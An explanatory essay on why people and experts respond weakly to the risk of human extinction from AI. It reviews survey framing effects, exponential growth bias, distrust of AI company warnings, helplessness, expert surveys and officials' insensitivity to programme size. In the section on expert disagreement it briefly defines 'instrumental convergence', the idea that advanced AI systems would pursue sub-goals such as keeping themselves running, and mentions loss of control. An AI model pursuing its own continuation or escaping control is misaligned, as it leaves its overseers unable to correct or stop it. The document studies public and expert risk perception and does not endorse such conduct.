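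The first survey's answer for AI, 2%, is 600,000 times the second's, 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, the first amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 267. Buffon's rule treats any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, so under it the median participant should worry about AI after the first survey but not after the second.

The second survey changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds format or the examples made the difference. The examples did have some effect. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a follow-up that left out the least likely examples. Several participants gave the lowest number on the new list. They may have been choosing whatever number seemed to mean "very unlikely."

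People could be doing the same with percentages, treating 1% or 2% as about the lowest possible answer. Karger also recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Someone who thinks in expected deaths would take that to mean 1.2 billion people. Khan may have been thinking of it more like a weather forecast, where a 15% chance of rain is low enough to leave the umbrella at home.

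The lower answer is not necessarily the more accurate one. Examples can also push an estimate up. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Estimates of deaths from stings can be checked against records, but there are no records of extinctions caused by AI, so nobody can check which format gives more accurate estimates of that risk.

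Even specialists can make mistakes when they choose examples of small probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a scale for rating AI risks in which each level is ten times as likely as the one below, and illustrates the levels with familiar events. It places being dealt a straight flush in poker between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and four of a kind one level lower. The real odds for a five-card hand are roughly 1 in 70,000 for a straight flush and 1 in 4,000 for four of a kind, so the scale has the two hands in the wrong order.

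People also answer differently when they respond in words rather than percentages. In April 2023, 66% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June, it asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 15%, the mean was 26%, and only 13% gave exactly zero. Unless opinion had changed dramatically in two months, many people who would call extinction "not at all likely" would also give it a chance of 5%, 10% or even 15%. Rethink Priorities warned that answers could depend heavily on how it posed the question.

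The audience at the Harvard event gave much higher estimates than AI researchers had. That audience was far from typical, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists its use of answer ranges as another possible reason for the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of experts also produce substantially different results depending on how the questions are framed. As of 2024, though, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the 1-in-X question on experts, who have usually thought about the subject before and might be harder to sway.

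Most of the public therefore probably don't have a firm estimate of the risk. They seem to have a rough sense that it is low, or worryingly high, and turn that into a number when asked. Kahneman and colleagues found something similar with legal cases, which people ranked in much the same order whatever scale they used.

The institute's surveys hint at the same stability. Respondents rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in the first format and twice as likely in the second, although both estimates were more than half a million times lower in the second. The estimate for any cause had to be at least as high as the one for AI, but the ratio between them could have changed much more.

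If that is right, it is a mistake to read much into a single percentage from a poll. A person who says "2%" and does nothing may not be ignoring 160 million expected deaths, because they may not have meant 2% as a literal probability. The same caution applies to the probabilities at which Coleman's participants said extinction should become society's top priority. Polls that repeat a question in the same format are still useful for tracking whether concern is rising.

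### Doubling every three months

Judging the danger from AI also means judging how capable the systems will become. People may get this wrong because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Suppose something doubles every three months, and a person assumes instead that it will keep adding the amount it added in the first three:

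| Time | Doubling every three months | Straight line from the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 16 | 5 |
| 2 years | 256 | 9 |

The two forecasts agree after one quarter, but after two years the straight line gives 9-fold growth when the real figure is 256-fold.

Laboratory evidence that people underestimate exponential growth goes back to at least 1975, when Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported that people who extended an exponential series by intuition fell far short of the right answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make this error about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that they may, but it bases this on the general tendency and doesn't test it.

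The same paper puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months, which would make systems more than three times as capable each year. At that rate, capabilities would grow about 11-fold in two years and about 380-fold in five. Extending the first seven months of growth in a straight line would give a little over 4-fold and about 10-fold. Someone who assumed straight-line growth would not be far wrong about next year's models, but the error would grow quickly after that.

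A system that is "three times as capable" by some measure also isn't necessarily three times as likely to kill anyone, and according to the paper, it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Exponential growth also can't continue forever. A person who expects AI progress to slow down may have good reasons, such as the cost of electricity and chips, to draw a nearly straight line, and researchers who recorded only that forecast would mistake it for a bias.

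Forecasters have underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* puts the corresponding figure for experts at 24.6%. These figures make the forecasters look worse than they were, because they cover only the advances that occurred, and a good forecaster will give low odds to some things that happen, along with many that don't. The figures also don't show that anyone assumed linear growth. The forecasters may have expected exponential growth and got the rate wrong, or doubted that it had begun. As Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line near its start.

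An underestimate of this kind would lead people to doubt the danger of AI rather than feel numb to it. Someone who notices that today's chatbots still make silly mistakes, and expects them to improve as slowly as they seemed to at first, could reasonably conclude that human extinction is a problem for their grandchildren.

Predictions about AI have also overestimated the pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasters tend to place human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the finding rests on limited data. People who remember the earlier predictions have a reason to distrust the latest ones, even if they understand exponential growth.

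## Other reasons for a weak response: doubt, distrust and helplessness

A person who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone can respond weakly without being numb to the risk. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. It then sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed. In an earlier survey, 59% had agreed and only 26% had disagreed.

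| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many people who gave the most common reason objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some of them might still have supported action on AI. Others named climate change, which may be why younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

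The people who said "not yet" often treated AI's current limits as reason enough not to worry. One couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably, and another, who had written a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984, noted that humanity had survived the 39 years since. This reasoning works only if people will have time to respond once the danger is obvious, and few of the comments addressed whether they will.

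Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons and may have made up the ones they gave after the fact. Someone who had shut out a feeling of dread would probably not give that as a reason. The comments are also three years old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

### Taking AI seriously without expecting the end

Some well-informed people take AI very seriously without organising their thinking around superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, a drug designed quickly by an AI system would still need years of clinical trials.

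They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. As models improve, they plan to repeat their first tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm.

Two of the three set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. An essay from the LPE Project, a law and political economy group, is more dismissive and predicts an AI-driven crisis caused by people overestimating the technology.

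Someone who agreed with Kapoor and colleagues might report little fear of extinction, want major reforms and vote based on the cost of living. A poll would group this person with someone who had never thought about the subject.

Most people's doubts probably have more to do with what they see AI do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts a manager who uses AI to search and tidy up emails with an Anthropic employee who spends all day watching new models improve. The employee also sees models weeks before the public does, so the two are judging from different evidence. If the manager is wrong to be calm, the reason may be limited evidence rather than an inability to feel the stakes.

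Researchers could distinguish doubt from numbing by giving people strong new evidence of danger, then asking them to estimate the risk and say how worried they are. A doubter who found the evidence convincing should give a higher estimate and worry more, while someone who was numb would give a higher estimate but worry no more than before.

### Saying "likely" without believing it

Some voters told The Argument's pollsters that AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't include AI in their top two issues. Doubt doesn't easily explain this, unless some of their answers about extinction weren't the kind of beliefs people act on.

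People sometimes use a survey to express something other than what they believe. In January 2017 the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and Donald Trump's, and asked which contained more people. Trump's crowd was obviously smaller, but 15% of his voters chose it, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's. Those Trump voters presumably saw the difference but wanted to show which side they were on.

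Some answers about AI may work the same way. The growing concern that YouGov recorded among liberals could partly express opposition to technology billionaires or Trump, though liberals may simply have heard more convincing warnings.

People can also give a sincere answer that has no effect on what they do. Someone may agree that extinction is likely when a pollster raises it, but hold that opinion only while answering the question. They may never have considered what it would mean for their pension or their children's education.

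Schaffner and Luks could check their respondents' answers against a photograph. Researchers can't do that with extinction or pay people afterwards for having predicted it, but they could offer money in advance, such as $1,000 now in return for $5,000 in ten years if humanity still exists. This is a good offer for someone who puts the chance of extinction before then at 90%, because the average repayment is only $500, but for someone who puts it at 1%, the average is $4,950. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a small bet of this kind with Yudkowsky, paying him $100 at once in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

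Many people would take the $1,000 because they need the money, so researchers would have to compare those who call extinction likely with those who don't. If both groups accepted equally often, the word "likely" probably meant little. The test would also miss anyone who expects extinction in 50 years.

### Warnings from the people who build it

Most of the best-known warnings come from people who build AI or used to. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined.

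A warning about AI could also be a form of advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that describing AI as immensely powerful supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* treats Amodei's January essay on existential risks as a masterpiece of this kind of sales pitch. His company, Anthropic, raised $30 billion the following month. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette companies, which responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with warnings about possible future risks.

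It is reasonable to ignore a warning that would be just as likely if the danger weren't real. Suppose a listener puts the chance that the danger is real at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If companies are three times as likely to give such warnings when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. If they would give the same warnings either way because fear attracts investors, the odds stay at 1 to 19.

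That argument is much weaker when the speaker gives something up to issue a warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. People with no stake in any AI company were also warning about extinction before the leading companies existed. And if frightening people were simply good marketing, every AI company would do it, but Meta for years employed LeCun, who ridicules such fears.

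People can take the same warning about AI as sincere or as marketing. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI under control, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder, which assumes that he meant it, or deliberate fear marketing weeks before Anthropic was due to go public.

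AI companies keep building the technology they warn about, whether or not their warnings are sincere. Axios calls "Then why are you racing to build it?" the obvious response to such a warning. Amodei answers that careful developers should build it before careless ones do. A listener who finds that unconvincing may decide that the danger can't be as bad as the company says, since people don't usually help build something they expect to kill their children.

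But distrust can also make people more afraid. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of Americans must have been both distrustful and concerned. To them, a reckless industry is part of the danger. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), which recorded 1,087 Americans talking about AI in their own words, quotes a 75-year-old woman in New Jersey who expects companies to cut corners on safety because profit comes first.

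So distrust probably explains why some people dismiss the warnings, but it is a poor explanation for low concern in general. The reaction to Coxon also counts against a strong version of numbing. Axios counted 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, by which time members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. But views are a weak measure of feeling, because many of them must have come from people who read one line and scrolled on.

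### The children you can't help

Helplessness differs from numbing because the person may feel the danger keenly. Some Americans see no way to act on their worry. Slingshot Strategies found a minority who were resigned to AI taking jobs because they thought the process had gone too far to stop. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Futurism describes, 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

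People can also feel ineffective when they aren't. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) use the title word to describe how people get less satisfaction from helping some people when they are aware of others they can't help. In their first experiment, 94 Swedish students who had just earned 70 kronor could give some of it to a hungry child. They gave an average of 26.5 kronor when they saw one child, but 20.2 when they saw two and could help only one.

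The later experiments mostly measured "warm glow", the good feeling people expect from helping. On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans expected a warm glow of 54.9 from helping one child. The figure for helping one child was 50.8 if they also saw another they couldn't help, and 47.1 if they saw six they couldn't help.

Students who rated several situations in turn expected to feel more warm glow from helping a single child than from helping six while a seventh went without help. Side-by-side comparison often corrects mistakes about numbers, but it didn't here.

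To find out why, Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six unhelped children with shapes, and the warm glow came back. It fell again when they used unpleasant pictures instead, such as a shark. Bad feelings from any source seem to affect how people feel about helping. People who felt worse about the children they couldn't help also expected less warm glow from helping the one they could.

This explanation is nearly the opposite of numbing, since the unhelped children reduce the warm glow only because people feel something for them.

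But the evidence is limited. Only the first experiment measured money, and the difference was about 6 kronor. The last two experiments were small, and their overall results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they need repeating with more people. In the American experiment, people who saw two children they could help and one they couldn't reported slightly more warm glow than people who saw only the two, though the difference could have been due to chance.

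If pseudoinefficacy extends to AI, it could weaken support for measures that remove only part of the danger. Cutting a 1% risk of extinction to 0.9% prevents 8 million expected deaths and leaves 72 million. Someone thinking about the 72 million might get little satisfaction from preventing the 8 million, and so not support the measure. That would be a mistake, but a single voter would be right to think that they can't bring about such a cut alone.

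Researchers could test for helplessness by offering people a step that works and seeing whether they take it, but numb people might take it too. *Helping when the desire is low* describes research in which people with little desire to help still did so if they expected their help to be effective. Researchers would therefore need to measure people's feelings before offering the step. Among those who took it, helplessness had held back the people who were frightened but inactive beforehand, while the people who had felt little had only needed a good enough reason to act.

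### Keeping death out of mind

People may also avoid the subject because it reminds them that they will die. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction fail partly for this reason. The paper relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people defend themselves by pushing the thought away and holding more tightly to their view of the world.

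This resembles Lifton's account of numbing, but here people fear for themselves, so it applies to extinction better than the research on charity does.

In the theory's best-known experiment, from 1994, Americans who had been thinking about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. A project called Many Labs 4 repeated the experiment with about 1,550 people at 17 sites and could not reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data. The experiment also tested whether people cling to their country, which is quite different from whether they avoid reading about AI.

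Trippenbach and colleagues point to how rarely people search the internet for "AI extinction". People avoiding the subject wouldn't search for it, but neither would people who found it boring or silly. They also report great public interest in news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Those stories are also about death, so a reminder of death can't be enough to drive people away.

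Nuclear war is harder for the theory to explain, because it threatened everyone with death and people still protested in large numbers. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that people's response depends on whether they can picture the danger, not on their fear of death.

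### A limited supply of worry

Perhaps people have no worry to spare for AI. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry", an idea Elke Weber popularised in research on climate change. If it is right, worry about one danger should fall when another becomes more pressing. American concern about climate change fell after the 2008 financial crisis, and Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal linked the drop to unemployment.

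The pandemic provided a better test, because a frightening new danger reached nearly everyone at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British adults about climate change in April 2019, and surveyed 1,858 of the same people again in June 2020. Neither belief in climate change nor its perceived seriousness had declined. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later found that public attention moved from climate change to the virus, but worry about climate change did not fall as worry about the virus grew and, if anything, rose with it.

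Attention seems to be limited in a way that worry isn't, because people can read or talk about only so much in a day but can fear several things at once. This matches polls in which many people say they are worried about AI but few choose it when they can name only two issues. It also fits the rise in worry about AI during a year when the cost of living remained the top issue. People in this position aren't numb, and their worry might start to affect their votes if other issues took up less of the news.

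### Far away and hard to picture

AI catastrophe may also feel remote. According to construal level theory, developed by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about distant things. Something can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to strangers, or is unlikely. A person planning next year's holiday thinks about rest and adventure, but the night before leaving thinks about socks and passports. For most people, AI extinction is distant in at least two of these ways, so if the theory is right, they will tend to think of it as an idea about humanity's future rather than something that might happen to them and their neighbours.

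According to the theory, abstract thinking makes people rely more on their general principles, so someone whose principles include the survival of the species might care more, not less. Because the theory is compatible with both strong and weak concern, it needs more detail before it can explain either.

Support for the theory has weakened too. A 2015 meta-analysis by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues found that distance had a moderate effect on abstract thinking. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed that evidence in 2022 to allow for unpublished failures, and concluded that the effect was much smaller, and the evidence for it much weaker, than the meta-analysis had suggested. In 2014, Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić repeated experiments on moral judgement and found that social distance had the effect the theory predicts, but distance in time had no consistent effect.

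Even for climate change, distance may not be the main obstacle. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them. With AI, some of what looks like distance may be ordinary doubt. The people who told Rethink Priorities "not yet" were predicting when AI would become dangerous, and if Hubinger is right about the next decade, they were wrong about the date.

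### Whether it is wrong to feel little

These explanations all assume that a weak response needs explaining. Some people would say that it is perfectly sensible, because a person with no influence over a danger has no reason to dwell on it. On this view, a nurse in Ohio who lies awake dreading AI suffers and loses sleep without making anyone safer.

That is a good reason not to dwell on the risk, but a weaker reason not to act. A person can vote for stricter rules on AI and then think about something else. And a small influence can matter when the stakes are very large. Suppose a campaign of 10 million people would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, preventing 8 million expected deaths, or 0.8 per member. If the campaign had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, that would fall to 0.0008 per member, about the same as a 1 in 1,250 chance of saving somebody's life, which many people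 would give up an afternoon for.

The figures are invented, and someone who thought the campaign would fail, or would let a more reckless country take the lead, could estimate the benefit as zero or negative. But their reason for staying at home would then be their judgement of the campaign rather than their lack of influence.

A different objection is that strong feelings lead to bad policy. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy, meaning feeling what someone else feels, works like a spotlight, drawing attention to one person and away from everyone else. He would rather people cared about others' welfare in a general way and decided how to help by weighing costs and benefits. Friedman's comparison of counterterrorism spending with the number of deaths suggests that fear can distort priorities too.

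In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) makes the related complaint that stories about rogue AI systems designing a supervirus are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't point towards realistic policies. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight AI copyright cases, so he has an interest in which AI harms get attention, but the worry is fair. A frightened public might demand a ban on robots that look like the ones in films and ignore laboratories that could make a pathogen.

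However, Bloom's argument does little to justify indifference. He wants people to care and to calculate, and anyone who puts the risk of extinction at even 1% will calculate a very large expected loss. His criticism is also limited to empathy for particular victims, whereas much of the fear of extinction is for oneself and one's family.

It is less clear that calculation can get people to act without some feeling behind it. *Helping when the desire is low* found that the desire to help was still the most important influence on whether people helped. The arithmetic made people less generous to Rokia without making them more generous to the millions of others who were hungry.

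## How AI experts and policymakers judge the same risks

Most people in the experiments on children, birds and gambles were students or online volunteers, who had little practice weighing lives and probabilities. AI researchers know the technology far better, and many government officials judge the value of public benefits as part of their job. If scope neglect and the other errors come mainly from inexperience, these two groups should make fewer of them.

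### Four ways to ask about extinction

The 5% median for AI researchers comes from a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about extinction in four ways. Three of the questions each went to a different random group, and the fourth went to everyone.

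| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

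Researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for AI causing extinction, but 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because researchers like round numbers, so a few more people answering 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The means differ more, at 16.2% for the first question and 9% for the fourth. The fourth question asked researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they could raise their estimate for extinction only by lowering another. People who saw only the extinction question didn't have to make that adjustment.

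Wording had an even larger effect on predictions of when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even people who know a lot about AI are evidently influenced by how a question is worded. Researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% chose a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the chance for several fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. The combined estimate was 2047 when the question was about automating every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation.

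The data are also three years old. Katja Grace ran another wave in 2024, but its results were still unpublished when she defended the survey's methods in *FAQ* (2025). In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI models the first question for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and still had to compare their answers with the researchers' answers from 2023.

Opinion has probably shifted since 2023, when 35% of researchers said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from them how large the shift was.

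The most recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these figures:

| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
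| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A 10% chance of losing at least 10% of humanity means at least 80 million expected deaths. Some of the forecasters thought smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules before anything that deadly happened.

The panel also gave a higher probability than the public, 62% versus 35%, to a much smaller harm: at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

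### Whether researchers mean 5%

College graduates who gave extinction from AI a 2% chance changed their answer to 1 in 30 million when the Forecasting Research Institute asked in a different format. Grace doubts that AI researchers are similarly writing 5% when they mean "very unlikely". Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and has no obvious reason to enter 5. Many researchers also gave answers far higher than 5%. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and someone trying to write a tiny number seems unlikely to enter 50% by mistake.

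These arguments are reasonable, but they don't replace the obvious test of asking researchers the 1-in-X question. Grace points out that only one study so far has found the drop.

Only about 15% of those invited took the survey, and people who fear AI may also have been more likely to respond. But the invitation didn't mention risk. Researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and few of them are likely to have taken part to spread alarm.

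### Important, but no more urgent than other work

If 5% is a real estimate of the chance of human extinction, it means 400 million expected deaths. The researchers' priorities don't obviously reflect that. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 possible AI harms deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme", below biased hiring decisions.

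That ranking is weak evidence of neglect. Researchers rated each harm separately, and a harm could score highly because it was likely, disastrous, or both. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, which may have raised their score. Some researchers may also have been thinking more of disempowerment than of deaths when they gave their 5% estimate.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that a highly advanced AI system would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. In the survey, 54% of researchers called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. The public similarly rates AI danger as serious when asked about it alone, but as unremarkable when it is listed with other risks. Researchers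 could defend their answers by saying that nobody can usefully work on the problem until the dangerous systems exist, though that was easier to say in 2023 than it is now.

About 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Many researchers may not know much about the arguments that AI is dangerous. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar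 with such ideas.

Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about a danger read about it. Other evidence suggests that familiarity makes little difference to people's estimates of the risk. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of the other researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's prior knowledge of the arguments was not significantly related to their estimates before the event.

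### Alarm at what one had already predicted

Some people who have worked on AI risk for years say that they believed in the danger long before they felt it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to explain this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He starts by noting that people who weren't worried about AI often become much more worried when a company releases a much better model, such as GPT-4. That makes sense if the model's abilities surprised them, but less sense if they had expected such a model all along.

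Carlsmith argues that a person's gut belief lags behind their considered belief. Someone can accept every step of an argument about powerful AI and still feel that it is only talk. He recalls looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was really supposed to think that computers would one day cover it. When people see a capable system on the screen, their gut belief catches up, and they feel alarmed by something they had already predicted.

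A little arithmetic shows why a foreseeable change of mind is a warning sign. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each:

estimate now = (chance of rapid progress × estimate if rapid) + (chance of slow progress × estimate if slow)

Suppose someone agrees with the expert panel that the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. For simplicity, this example leaves out anything in between. If they think rapid progress has a 25% chance, they should put the risk at 4% today (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%) and raise it to 10% if progress proves rapid. But if they are already 90% sure of rapid progress, they should say 9.2% now. A person who says 2%, and expects to say 10% after the next few models come out, is leaving out evidence they already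 have.

The rule concerns the average change in an estimate, not the direction of the change. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster this year can be 90% sure that their estimate will fall to zero by the end of the year. The 10% chance that it will rise to 100% balances the likely fall.

The rule also doesn't apply to feelings. A patient who agreed to a risky operation months ago may be much more frightened the night before, though the risk hasn't changed. This fits Loewenstein and colleagues' argument that fear responds to how immediate a danger is. So a burst of alarm at an expected event is a mistake only if the person's estimates or plans change with it, as they often will. Someone who waits to feel the danger before acting will start late, and with AI the delay could matter a good deal.

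### What experts report, and what researchers have measured

Carlsmith bases his account of the gut on his own experience and that of people he knows. More personal testimony has appeared since. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. One of them, Stephanie Chan, has worked in AI for a decade and says she is surprised every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who gave public warnings in September, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

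Chan's experience is close to the error in the arithmetic. A forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction should eventually raise their predictions enough to sometimes be surprised in the other. Christiano's statement is harder to classify because new evidence may have changed his estimate, in which case his gut feelings played no part.

The measured evidence is about forecasts, and it is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, by late 2025, AI models had exceeded most panellists' short-term expectations on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the spring of 2026, both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict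 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecasts were mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. This group expected very advanced AI by 2040, and three-quarters of its members put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. So people can take the danger seriously without being repeatedly surprised by AI progress.

None of these studies measured fear. To test Carlsmith's idea, researchers could ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, how worried they are, and how they would answer both questions if a particular advance happened within a year. After the advance, the researchers would ask again. If Carlsmith is right, the experts' estimates would change roughly as they had predicted, but their worry would rise more than they had expected. Including an advance that didn't happen would also help, because worry might have risen anyway.

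### Ten times the money for a thousand times the benefit

Officials have to turn their judgements into budgets. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested how well 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies do this. All had jobs that involved producing, interpreting or acting on evidence about government programmes. Most were senior, and the most common pay grade was the second highest of 15. The largest groups came from the Department of Education (28%) and the Department of Health and Human Services (23%).

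Each official read about six imaginary programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Three bullet points gave the number of people the programme reached, how it affected them and how long the effect lasted. Toma and Bell multiplied these to get the total impact in person-years. For example, a programme might reach a million people and lead 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a community group. If one in 100 of those who clicked joined, and the benefit lasted a year, the programme's impact would be 1,000 person-years (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1).

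The officials then chose the highest cost at which they would recommend funding the programme. The options ranged from less than $1,000 to $1 billion. Different officials saw different versions of the programme, and the strongest had 1,000 times the impact of the weakest.

Toma and Bell summarise the answers with an elasticity, which works like the exponent b in the power curve for deaths. An elasticity of 1 means twice the impact gets twice the money, and 0 means impact makes no difference. The officials' elasticity was 0.33. At that rate, doubling the impact raises the amount by about a quarter (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26), and multiplying the impact by 1,000 raises it only about tenfold.

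The officials were most sensitive to how long the benefits lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58. Their elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.24, so benefits that reached ten times as many people got only about 1.7 times the money. A representative sample of 500 Americans had an overall elasticity of 0.21, but the gap between them and the officials could have been due to chance. The public's elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.32, which was, if anything, higher than the officials'.

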